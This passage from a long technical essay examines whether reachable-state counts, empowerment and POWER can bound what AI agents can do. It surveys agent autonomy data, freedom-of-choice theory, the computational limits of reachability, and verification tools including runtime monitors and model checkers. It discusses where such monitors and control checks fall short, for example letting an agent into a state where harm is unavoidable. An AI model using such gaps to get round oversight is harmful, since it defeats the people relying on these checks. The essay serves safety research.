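Osogami also proposes a stricter rule, that an agent is not fit for deployment if it has too many possible actions for anyone to ensure each one is safe. An agent with a tool that runs any script seems to fail this test. Banning such tools would make the step limit much more meaningful, but it would also rule out ordinary coding agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of a sample of about a million tool calls.

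### How long agents work unattended

The newest direct count of consecutive actions comes from the 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which ran from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic found that each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 5 for novices at the task and 12 for experts. It rose to about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

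Not all of these actions were autonomous in Osogami's sense, because Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default. In its earlier study, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. But the count of actions per prompt leaves out non-interactive use, where an agent is most likely to work alone for a long time.

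The earlier study also measured how long runs lasted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Time is an imperfect substitute for counting actions, because a faster model or several helpers working in parallel can take more actions in a shorter run.

More recent figures suggest much longer unattended work, but they are measured in hours or days rather than steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (November 2026) that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. These task lengths usually describe how long a person would need. METR warns that its own measure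 of task length reflects a task's difficulty, not how long an agent runs, and that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, does report running time, but this is a total across all of OpenAI's research agents, many of which work in parallel. None of these figures can be converted into a number of consecutive actions.

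Developers are also moving away from fixed stopping points. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was testing a mode in which its coding agent creates follow-up tasks for itself and works until someone tells it to stop. Osogami's proposal would require such an agent to pause at its limit, no matter how well it was doing.

A limit of 100 actions would rarely interrupt the interactive sessions that Anthropic studied, but it would stop the longer scenarios in *AgencyBench*. Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent without approving every action if they can step in when it matters. Its experienced users approved fewer actions in advance but interrupted the agent in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for new users.

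Regulators could also designate only irreversible actions, which made up about 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. If these were spread evenly, a run of ten actions would include one about 8% of the time, so requiring approval for each would interrupt the agent fairly rarely. But that rule would let through the backup that fills the disk, since making a backup looks harmless and easy to undo. Osogami wants to count sequences in order to catch this kind of harm, which builds up over many ordinary actions.

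## Does a larger reachable set mean more power?

The size of a reachable set is a poor measure of danger. Forbidding deletion on the file server removes all the danger, but it cuts the reachable set only from thirteen states to twelve. Empowerment, the information that the agent's actions can carry into the future state, falls only from 3.70 bits to 3.58. Forbidding a harmless file arrangement would reduce both by the same amount. The size of the set could still be a good measure of power in general, meaning how much the agent could bring about, good or bad. Relative reachability (the average loss in the reachability of states), empowerment and POWER (attainable reward averaged over many goals) all depend on that idea to some extent. Safety proofs don't, because they only concern whether the agent can reach particular states.

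### How the description changes the count

The modeller has to decide what counts as a separate state. Suppose the agent could always choose any of a thousand names for its backup, but the name wasn't part of the model. If the modeller starts recording the name, R1 (backup made) splits into a thousand states. The model now has 1,012 states instead of 13, although the server hasn't changed.

| Measure | Scratch folder, L | Production folder, R | L after the split | R after the split |
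|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 9 | 3 | 9 | 1,002 |
| One-step empowerment, in bits | 3.17 | 1.58 | 3.17 | 9.97 |
| POWER of a patient agent | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Relative reachability penalty for moving there from S | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Worst-case probability of deletion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every measure that counts states or averages over them now ranks the folders in the opposite order. After the split, an agent with random preferences has its favourite state in the production folder 99% of the time, so going there is better for "most goals". Thorstad's network of harmless sheep-counting states shows the same weakness. Only the probability of deletion stays the same, because splitting a harmless state doesn't change the unsafe set.

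Empowerment avoids part of the problem because it excludes details the agent doesn't control, such as a name the server picks at random, but it still counts details the agent controls but nobody cares about.

### The argument for counting

The attraction of counting is that it doesn't require anyone to say which options are valuable. Economists have studied what follows from this in their work on freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three axioms for ranking sets of options:

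- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- **Strict monotonicity:** two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They prove that anyone who accepts all three must rank sets by the number of options. In the file server example, an agent that can only end in R1 has no choice, and neither does one that can only end in R2, so their freedom is equal. If each can also end in L, independence keeps them equal, so {R1, L} offers as much freedom as {R2, L}. Replacing L with L1 in the same way shows that {R2, L} offers as much as {R2, L1}. Any two pairs are therefore equal, and the same steps work for larger sets. Strict monotonicity then ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

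Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this counting principle "naive". Anyone who accepts all the axioms of their theorem must also accept counting, so a reader who finds counting absurd has reason to reject at least one axiom.

Critics who want preferences to matter reject the axiom of indifference between no-choice situations. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees) states it as the claim that two single-option sets always give equal freedom. This is fairly easy to accept, since an agent that can only delete a database and an agent that can only back it up both have no choice. The independence axiom causes a problem by extending the claim to larger sets. It implies that an agent that can wait or delete the database has exactly as much freedom as one that can wait or back it up.

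Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, weaken the axiom. They call an option essential if removing it from a set would reduce freedom. On one reading, an essential option is the best in the set according to at least one preference a reasonable person might have. Under the weaker axiom, two sets with one option each offer equal freedom only if both options are essential when the sets are combined. To compare two larger sets, Puppe and Xu pool them, find the essential options in the pool and count how many of these each set contains. Simple counting is the special case in which every option is always essential.

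Suppose every reasonable preference ranks a backup above a deletion. Deletion is then never the best option in the production folder, so forbidding it takes away no freedom. Forbidding the file arrangement L3 does take away freedom if somebody could reasonably want L3 most. This rule therefore distinguishes two restrictions that would be equivalent under counting.

However, it requires deciding which preferences are reasonable, and its rankings can form a cycle. In Puppe and Xu's example, having option x makes y, z and w pointless but not u and v. The set {y, z, w} ranks above {u, v} by three essential options to two, {u, v} ranks above {x} by two to one, and {x} ranks above {y, z, w} by one to zero.

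Near-duplicates are a separate problem for counting. Basteck and Lojkine (2025) recall in *Power and freedom in mechanisms* that, if freedom is measured by counting options, someone who can already choose a blue car becomes freer when a red one is added. They treat two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference that person might have. This would merge the thousand backup names, provided nobody could care about the name.

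Basteck and Lojkine also prove that if all preference orders are equally likely, a person with more options is at least as likely to get their first choice, at least as likely to get one of their first two, and so on. This is probably the best defence of counting options to measure the power of an agent with unknown goals, but it assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite.

### What empowerment guarantees about new goals

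Ji and colleagues, who distinguished potential from effective empowerment, prove a similar result for agents that receive their goal late. The agent first learns a set of skills, each a policy that leads to different future states. It then receives a goal, which is a reward for each state, and picks the skill that earns the most. The rewards are independent random numbers with an average of zero, so an agent with only one skill would earn zero on average.

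Write J for the average reward from the best skill, and I for the information that the choice of skill carries into the future state. In any world with finitely many states,

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), where c is about 0.8.

The formula measures I in natural units, and a bit is about 0.69 of these, so each bit guarantees an average reward of about 0.34. With the best possible skills, I equals the agent's empowerment. For a very patient agent on the file server, with all thirteen states weighted equally, the theorem gives:

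| Starting state | Empowerment in bits | Guaranteed average reward | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3.70 | 1.27 | 6.01 |
| L | 3.17 | 1.09 | 5.35 |
| R | 1.58 | 0.54 | 3.05 |
| R1 or R2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee is loose, but empowerment ranks the states correctly here. Ji and colleagues found in small experiments that the bound gets tighter as actions reach their targets more reliably, and looser as the number of possible targets grows.

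The theorem also allows for some changes in how states are described. Each state has a weight, and the variance of its reward is one divided by that weight. If a modeller splits a state in half, each half gets half the weight and twice the variance. In Ji and colleagues' example, this keeps the distribution of the agent's average reward the same, whereas using a fixed variance for every state would have halved the variance of that average. But the example assumes that the agent splits its time evenly between the halves. It doesn't cover backup names that the agent can choose, and someone still has to set the weights.

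### Where the guarantee stops

A lower bound doesn't determine which of two states is better. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which the agent can reliably reach either of two places with one from which it can aim for any of three but sometimes misses. If the agent in the second state hits its target 80% of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other two places at random, its empowerment is 0.66 bits, compared with 1 bit in the first state. But if each place has an independent reward with a variance of 1, the agent earns 0.59 on average in the second state and 0.56 in the first, because having a third place to aim for raises the average reward more than the lost reliability lowers it.

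The guarantee does not hold in a continuous world. A robot arm that can put a cup in any of a million distinguishable positions, all within a millimetre of each other, has about 20 bits of empowerment. But if rewards change smoothly with distance, all the positions are worth nearly the same, so the arm gains almost nothing by choosing between them. Ji and colleagues prove that if all the positions are within a distance ε of some point, and the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the best and worst choices differ by at most 2ε. The number of positions inside that region can grow without limit, and empowerment grows with it.

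Uneven rewards cause the same failure in a finite world. An agent that can give a backup any of a thousand names has nearly 10 bits of empowerment. But if every goal it might receive concerns the contents of a different server, it can't adapt to any of them. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent can have arbitrarily many bits of empowerment and still gain nothing from adapting.

The theorem is also of limited use for restricting an agent. It shows that high empowerment gives an agent some ability to pursue new goals, but a safety bound relies on low empowerment making an agent harmless, which isn't true in general. For example, an agent that can only wait or delete a database has just 1 bit of empowerment, but it can still destroy the data.

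### From attaining goals to having influence

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect empowerment with Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power, which adds up a person's chances of attaining each of N possible goals. Between the two they put goal revelation, the number of bits that an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

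B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment,

where B is a minimum that they calculate from the person's chances of success. If the N goals are equally likely and the person fails with average probability p, then

B = log₂ N − h(p) − p × log₂(N − 1),

where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. B is 0 if the person does no better than an observer guessing at random. With two goals and a 90% chance of attaining either, B is 0.53 bits. The proof has three steps:

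- If no course of events attains two goals at once, an observer can guess the person's goal by looking at which one came true. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the success rate of these guesses into a minimum number of bits.
- The goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so events can't reveal more about the goal than the actions carried into them.
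- Empowerment is the maximum over all ways of behaving, including the person's actual one.

For an AI agent, the same mathematics does give a kind of upper limit. An agent with 1 bit of empowerment can't reliably attain each of a hundred different goals, but attaining a single harmful one may be enough to make it dangerous.

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can give a person one of two control panels. The person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One panel has seven switches that affect nothing the person wants. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences of events and their empowerment is 9 bits, but they can't attain any goal. The other panel lets them go straight to whichever goal they choose, so they always succeed, but their empowerment is only 3.70 bits.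 A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would give them the panel of useless switches, and adding more switches would raise that panel's empowerment further.

If the person flipped the switches at random, their actions would carry information into the world, but none about their goal. Goal revelation can be misleading too. Suppose a panel has a 90% chance of achieving whichever of two goals the person pursues, and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wiring so that pursuing either goal brings about the other, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

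These examples are contrived, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a simulated person chose among eight actions that led with random probabilities to five outcomes, each a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and B 0.274.

They then ranked the 50 states in each environment by all three measures. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order) was 0.75 between empowerment and goal revelation, and 0.58 between empowerment and B. The same state ranked first under both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and under both goal revelation and B in 41.8%.

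Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time, so this agreement is more impressive than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a coin flip. But as they point out, the simulations favoured agreement, because every outcome was a goal and nobody could have influence over irrelevant details. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also fell from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions. Counting seems to work fairly well once somebody has removed the irrelevant details from the model.

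### When POWER and empowerment disagree

Empowerment can mismeasure power even when every state matters, because the standard version depends only on where the agent can be after exactly n steps. In an appendix to their paper on power-seeking, Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which a state's empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never converges as n grows. By contrast, POWER converges as the agent becomes more patient.

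They also describe two states that have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over what happens along the way. In a simple version, an agent passes through one of two rooms and ends in one of two gardens. In one house, each room leads only to its own garden, so choosing the room also determines the garden. In the other, both rooms have doors to both gardens, so the agent can choose the room and the garden separately. In both houses, the agent's empowerment at the start is 1 bit, whether measured over one step or two. But only the house with more doors always lets the agent have both the room and the garden it wants, and POWER is higher there.

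Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the agent's influence over the whole course of events might fix this, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure of that kind. By such a measure, there would be four routes in one house and two in the other. So the example shows a fault in the standard formula, but not in counting itself.

POWER and reachable sets have another fault in common, because both include things the agent could do only if it knew how. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some policy chooses the winning ticket but you don't have the power to win. They also describe a state that leads to three final states, two of which can each be reached by only one action out of 10^(10^10). A neighbouring state leads to only two final states, each reached by half of the actions. The first state has the larger reachable set and usually the higher POWER, but any real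 agent would find the second more useful.

They solve this by calculating POWER using the best policies that the agent can actually find. Suppose rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent starts one step before these two states. It scores 0.50 if it acts at random, 0.75 once it can reach the three easy final states, and 0.83 once it can reach all five. This describes the agent's present power better but makes a worse safety bound, because the score rises as the agent learns. For example, an agent that can't guess a password might later find it in a file.

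### What would help to settle the question

Supporters of counting can accept that the number of reachable states means little until someone chooses how to describe them. Any list of goals will have gaps, and a count might include newly reachable states that nobody thought to value, which supporters of weighting by value can accept. The two positions have more in common than they seem to, because deciding which states to treat as different already requires a view of which differences could matter. Basteck and Lojkine's rule for merging outcomes makes that view explicit.

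They also distinguish an agent's freedom, its influence over outcomes that matter to itself, from its power over others. For example, if three people take turns picking one of the objects a, b and c, the first person has three options. But if the other two both prefer a to b and b to c, the first person can only determine whether the second gets a or b.

Power over others seems closer to what AI safety needs. Suppose the server's users care only about whether the database exists. From S, the agent can bring about two outcomes for them. Forbidding deletion reduces that to one, while forbidding a file arrangement or recording the backup's name doesn't change the count. The count now reflects the harm, but only because somebody decided what the users care about. With that knowledge, a designer could also have declared every state without the database unsafe and proved that the agent can't reach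 one.

Measurements on real agents could show how much the choice of how to describe states matters in practice. Researchers could test a coding agent under several sets of permissions, count the states it can reach under each, and repeat the count with coarser and finer descriptions. If the permission sets ranked in roughly the same order by number of reachable states each time, the objection about splitting states would be much weaker.

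They could then give the same agent a wide range of tasks under each set of permissions, including harmful tasks in a sealed test environment, and record which ones it completes. A count would be a useful warning sign if success at the harmful tasks rose and fell with it. Song and colleagues' experiments on imitation websites don't test this, because they compared different models and sites instead of different permissions.

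For the people who use an AI system, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measurement that needs only two numbers from its logs. One is P, how often users attain the goal they are pursuing. The other is the average number of the N possible goals that a session satisfies, whether or not the user wanted them. Dividing this by N gives q, the rate at which users would succeed by luck. Goal revelation is then at least

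P × log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q)).

With four goals, a 90% success rate and an average of one goal satisfied per session, the minimum is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. A falling figure could mean that users are losing control. The figure is also positive when a system reliably gives people something other than what they wanted, so an operator would have to check that P is higher than q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the figure only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its own score would corrupt the measurement.

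## Can reachable sets be computed for systems of realistic size?

A program can list the thirteen states of the file server instantly, but a slightly larger system can have more states than any computer could store. Suppose a company runs five agents and keeps its files in twenty folders, and each agent can separately be allowed to read, write to or delete each folder. That makes 5 × 20 × 3 = 300 yes-or-no permissions, which can combine in 2^300 ways, or about 2×10^90. A computer with a terabyte of memory could store about 27 billion of these states.

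Researchers call this state-space explosion. Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so the number grows exponentially as a system gains components. Ten separate copies of the file server together have 13^10 states, about 138 billion.

### Large states and long horizons

The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially, but with the length of the horizon. An agent with 20 tools can make about 10^13 different sequences of ten calls, even if it can use each tool in only one way.

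The reachable set can't be much larger than the number of call sequences or the number of possible states. If every call has exactly one result, ten calls can lead to at most 10^13 states, a tiny fraction of the 2×10^90 possible. From 70 calls onwards there are more sequences than states, so many sequences must end in the same state as another, and a program can save work by merging them. On the file server, the agent's 471 different ten-step sequences lead to only thirteen states.

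Computing over a long horizon takes little computation when there are few states. Baheri and Wei's model of a file system has sixteen abstract states and 96 state-action pairs. Each round of the worst-case recursion needs at most 96 × 16 multiplications, so a thousand-step horizon needs at most about 1.5 million, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. If the state were described by 300 facts, there would be too many possible states for the same program to finish even the first round.

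### What theory rules out

The rules for a system with 300 facts might fit on a few pages. Deciding from such a compact description whether the system can reach an unsafe state is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the description, however long the calculation takes. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but few researchers expect one.

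Checking whether one state can lead to another takes surprisingly little memory. To find out whether state x can lead to state y within 2^300 steps, a program can try every possible midpoint m and check whether x can lead to m, and m to y, within 2^299 steps each. After 300 such halvings, each check covers a single step. The program has to store only 300 midpoints of 300 bits each, or about 11 kilobytes, but it would run for far longer than it would take to list all the states.

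Having several agents also makes the problem harder. When every agent can see the whole state, checking what a group of them can bring about is fast relative to the size of the game. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always answer it, when agents remember everything and have incomplete information about each other. This is the realistic case for language-model agents, which don't usually see each other's reasoning.

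Reachability is also undecidable for a single agent that can run any program with unlimited memory. Suppose an analyser could always determine whether a script will ever delete the database. For any program, we could write a script that runs it without access to the database and then deletes the database. The script would delete the database exactly when the program finishes, so the analyser could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Real computers have limited memory and therefore finitely many states, but a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 137 billion states, too many to check one by one.

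A fixed horizon makes the problem decidable again if the agent has finitely many actions and each has finitely many possible results. There are then finitely many paths, and a program can in principle check them all. Each action must also be guaranteed to end, because if one can run a script with no time limit, the problem may be undecidable even for a horizon of one step.

### Whether an access right can leak

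The best-known result of this kind in computer security is about permissions. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access. Each cell lists that user's or program's rights to that thing, such as reading or writing. Commands check whether certain rights are present, then add or remove rights, rows or columns. The safety problem is to determine whether someone can acquire a particular right they don't have now.

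"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer's permissions as a table of the rights each user or program has to each object, with a fixed set of commands that can change the table. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether some sequence of commands would leak a given right, meaning enter it in a cell that didn't already contain it. This holds even under "surprisingly weak assumptions". Because commands can add rows and columns, the table can grow without limit and serve as a computer's memory, with the commands as its program. The commands can be written so that the right leaks exactly when the program finishes, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a program will finish.

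An agent that can open accounts, start other agents and share its access with them works in a system of this kind. If nobody can create anything new, the table for five agents and twenty folders stays at 300 facts. The problem is then decidable, though solving it may still take too long.

Some restricted systems are decidable even when the table can grow. One restriction allows each command to make only a single change. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited* explain that a command then can't both create a user and give it a right. All new users therefore start out alike, and the proof shows that an analyst needs to consider adding only one. But the restriction also rules out a command that creates a file and makes its creator the owner, which is how most operating systems create files.

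The difficulty of the restricted problem is also easy to get wrong. The 1976 paper placed it in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the proof wrongly assumed rights could be treated as only accumulating.

A tighter restriction gives a much faster answer. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system, also in 1976, in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size. In their take-grant model, a program can take rights from something it has a "take" right over, pass its own rights to something it has a "grant" right over, create new objects and give up rights. The designer loses flexibility because every transfer of access has to follow these rules.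 A company setting up permissions for agents would probably find it easier to choose a system like this than to verify an unrestricted one.

### Making the calculation smaller

Verification researchers have found several ways to avoid listing every state. One is to represent a whole set of states with a formula. For example, "agent 1 can delete folder 1" describes half of the 2×10^90 states. A symbolic model checker operates on these formulas to compute an action's effect on all the states in a set at once. By 1990, researchers had used this method on circuit designs with more than 10^20 states. The method gives exact answers, but the formulas may not stay short. For circuits that multiply numbers, the most common kind of formula grows exponentially.

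Partial-order reduction avoids checking the same actions in every possible order. An agent can rename ten unrelated files in 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 combinations of old and new names. If the order doesn't affect safety, the program can check just one, which has eleven states. The method loses no accuracy, but it helps only when actions are independent, so it doesn't help with two backups that compete for the last space on a disk.

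Abstraction treats many states as one, as Baheri and Wei do with transcripts. It is hard to know which states to merge. Counterexample-guided refinement starts with a crude model and splits merged states that cause false alarms. When merging the file server's two folders causes a false alarm, the program checks the dangerous path in the full model, finds that it is impossible, and splits the merged state. If the path were possible there, the danger would be real. The process may end quickly with a small model, or it may keep splitting states until the model is nearly as large as the original. For systems with infinitely many states, it may never end.

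Decomposition means checking a system in parts. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines it with refinement to verify software too large to check at once. A language model proposes a contract for each function in a program, stating what the function requires and what it guarantees. A solver then checks each function separately, using the other functions' contracts in place of most of their code.

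In one example, a function reads four bytes from a given memory address. The language model first proposes a contract that requires the address not to be null. The solver finds a case that meets this contract but has fewer than four readable bytes, though no caller in the program produces that case. The language model then tightens the contract to require four readable bytes, and the solver proves that the function is safe under it.

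The system found confirmed defects in software that had already been heavily tested. But the proof of each function depends on its contract, and code outside the program may call the function without meeting that contract. Checking functions separately can also produce false alarms, because the system traces a suspected bug back through a chain of callers one link at a time. Each link may be possible on its own even though no single run of the program could follow the whole chain.

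Sampling gives up proof altogether. To estimate the probability that a given policy reaches an unsafe state, one can simply run it many times. The number of independent runs needed for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ is at most

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating the probability that a policy reaches an unsafe state to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes 18,445 runs, whether the system has thirteen states or 2×10^90. However, the estimate applies only to the policy that was run, and an error of one percentage point is far too large for a rare catastrophe.

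### Translating steps into a logic formula

Bounded model checking determines whether a system can violate a property within k steps. A program translates the question into a formula that has a solution only if some path of at most k steps leads to a violation. A general-purpose solver then looks for a solution. Sun and colleagues use an existing bounded model checker, and others exist for programs written in C, Rust and Java.

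A two-step translation for the file server is short enough to write out. The scratch folder and the backup don't help the agent delete the database, so the formula can leave them out. It uses four kinds of true-or-false variable:

- p_t: the agent has entered the production folder by step t.
- d_t: the database is gone by step t.
- e_t: the agent's next action after step t is to enter the production folder.
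- x_t: the agent's next action after step t is to delete the database.

All of the following must be true together:

Start: not p_0, and not d_0.

First step: p_1 = (p_0 or e_0), and d_1 = (d_0 or (p_0 and x_0)).

Second step: p_2 = (p_1 or e_1), and d_2 = (d_1 or (p_1 and x_1)).

Harm: d_0 or d_1 or d_2.

Since p_0 and d_0 are false, d_1 is false too, so the last line requires d_2 to be true. That requires p_1 and x_1, and p_1 requires e_0. The solution is to enter the folder and then delete the database, which gives the designer a specific plan to block. If the designer removes the delete action, x_0 and x_1 are always false, so the formula has no solution. This proves that the agent can't delete the database within two steps.

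For 300 facts and 20 tools, a ten-step formula has 300 × 11 + 20 × 10 = 3,500 variables, and each further step adds 320. The formula grows linearly with the horizon, even though the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. This is how Metere's solver could check 100 calls in a few seconds.

The main drawback is that this gives no guarantee after step k. Raising k until the formula covers every reachable state may not be feasible. For example, a 300-bit counter that goes up by one at each step takes about 2×10^90 steps to reach its last value. Even a short formula can be very hard to solve.

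### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

How hard such formulas can be to solve is a central question in computer science. In the standard version of the problem, 3-SAT, each formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, and each condition requires at least one of up to three variables to have a particular value. Trying every combination of n variables takes about 2^n steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes an algorithm from 1985 that replaces the 2 with the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 3,500 variables, that reduces the worst case from about 10^1,054 steps to about 10^731.

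Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It held that improvements of this kind are all anyone can hope for, because every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial multiplied by

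2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent still grows with n, but slightly more slowly than n itself. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found its core algorithm without human input. Both algorithms can also count a formula's solutions.

This improves the theoretical worst case for bounded model checking. If the horizon is fixed and the rules for each step are short, the time needed now grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of facts. This makes no difference in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Solvers can finish in seconds because formulas from real systems have a structure they can exploit.

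P versus NP is still open, so nobody knows whether 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers have considered the algebraic problem a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

Fortnow also points out in Computational Complexity that the new algorithm offers no improvement for some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A long horizon similarly adds variables in bounded model checking. With 100 steps, the 300 facts and 20 tools become 32,300 variables, so the saving can disappear if the horizon has to grow with the system.

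Reachability is still PSPACE-complete, because that result did not depend on the refuted hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't reduce the number of states, so listing them takes as much computation as before.

### The sizes that current methods can handle

For systems whose state changes continuously, feasibility depends mostly on the number of state variables. Exact Hamilton–Jacobi solvers store a value at every point of a grid. With 100 points per variable, four variables need 100 million values, which fit easily in a laptop's memory. Six variables need a trillion values, or about eight terabytes, and twelve need 10^24. Georgia Tech's *Reachability Theory* puts the practical limit at three or four variables.

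Decomposition raises that limit somewhat. Amii, a Canadian AI institute, describes a method that splits a system into smaller ones and assumes that each variable missing from a smaller system takes the worst value it can within certain bounds. The method handled a six-variable model of a car that was previously intractable. The result is still guaranteed to be safe, but it may forbid some safe manoeuvres, because the real variables rarely take their worst values.

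Learned solvers replace the grid with a neural network, which doesn't have to store a value for every point. By 2021, they had handled a problem with nine state variables, in which three vehicles avoid one another. But like Nakamura and colleagues' image-based filter, these networks only approximate the solution, so their output is not a proof until someone bounds the error.

The competition tools that Sasaki and colleagues describe computed reachable sets for some systems with twelve state variables. This was easier than finding the best action in every state, because the tools only had to follow one fixed controller for a few seconds from a small range of starting states.

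Results for language-model agents are more modest. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the 38 studies it covers showed model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks, such as repairing software, whose plans may involve hundreds of actions. By length alone, a typical run in Anthropic's study of Claude Code would be short enough for these systems, but the scenarios in *AgencyBench* would be too long.

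Agents that follow a workflow fixed in advance are easier to check. AgentProof, one of the tools in the survey, checked workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 workflows it examined, 55% broke a rule about human approval. But most deployed agents decide what to do as they go, so there is no complete graph to check beforehand.

Monitors that run alongside an agent check one action at a time, so the time per check doesn't depend on the length of the plan. AgentSpec, another tool in the survey, takes milliseconds per rule. But AgentSpec gives no assurance about later actions, so it can let an agent enter a state from which harm is unavoidable.

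The number of steps becomes a serious obstacle mainly when the model also has to represent many facts, so the limit of 30 actions does not hold for every model. Metere's proof covered 100 calls, and Baheri and Wei's recursion could cover thousands, because both used very small models.

### The cost of penalties and empowerment

The measures that don't rely on a list of unsafe states have the same difficulty, and some take more computation. The table shows how many values or sequences the most direct exact calculation has to cover. The counts assume that every action has exactly one result.

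| Measure | What the calculation covers | Thirteen-state server | 300 facts and 20 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reach probability | Every state | 13 | 2×10^90 |
| Relative reachability | Every pair of states | 169 | 4×10^180 |
| Attainable utility, with five auxiliary rewards | Every action in every state, for each reward | 125 | 2×10^92 |
| Empowerment over ten steps, from one state | Every sequence of ten actions | 471 | 10^13 |

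Relative reachability takes by far the most computation for a large system, because it scales with the square of the number of states. Attainable utility takes only about a hundred times as much computation as the worst-case probability. Empowerment takes little computation over a short horizon because it starts from one state, but the amount grows quickly as the horizon lengthens. Salge and colleagues mention earlier work on 15-step empowerment with twelve options at each step, which makes about 1.5×10^16 sequences, so the researchers had to try a random subset. Salge and colleagues' own method allocates more of its samples to first moves that have already led to new states.

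When results are uncertain, empowerment becomes harder still, because a program also has to find the best probability for choosing each sequence.

All these calculations need a model of what each action does, or an estimate learned from experience. Salge and colleagues used a complete model of their simulated world. Turner and colleagues learned attainable utility by trial and error, which let them apply their penalty in SafeLife, a world with billions of possible states. An estimate was enough because a penalty doesn't have to be exact. A small error makes the agent slightly more or less cautious than it should be. But if a safety proof relies on a reachable set, leaving out a single state can invalidate the proof.

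## Can an open environment be modelled well enough for the bound to hold?

A reachability proof is about a model, and its result applies to the real system if the model includes every transition the real system can make. Let φ(r) be the model state that represents a real situation r. For every situation r, every action a and every situation r′ that could follow, the model must list φ(r′) among the possible results of taking a in φ(r). The model's k-step reachable set then covers everything the real system can reach in k steps, because the real system starts inside the set and none of those steps can take it out.

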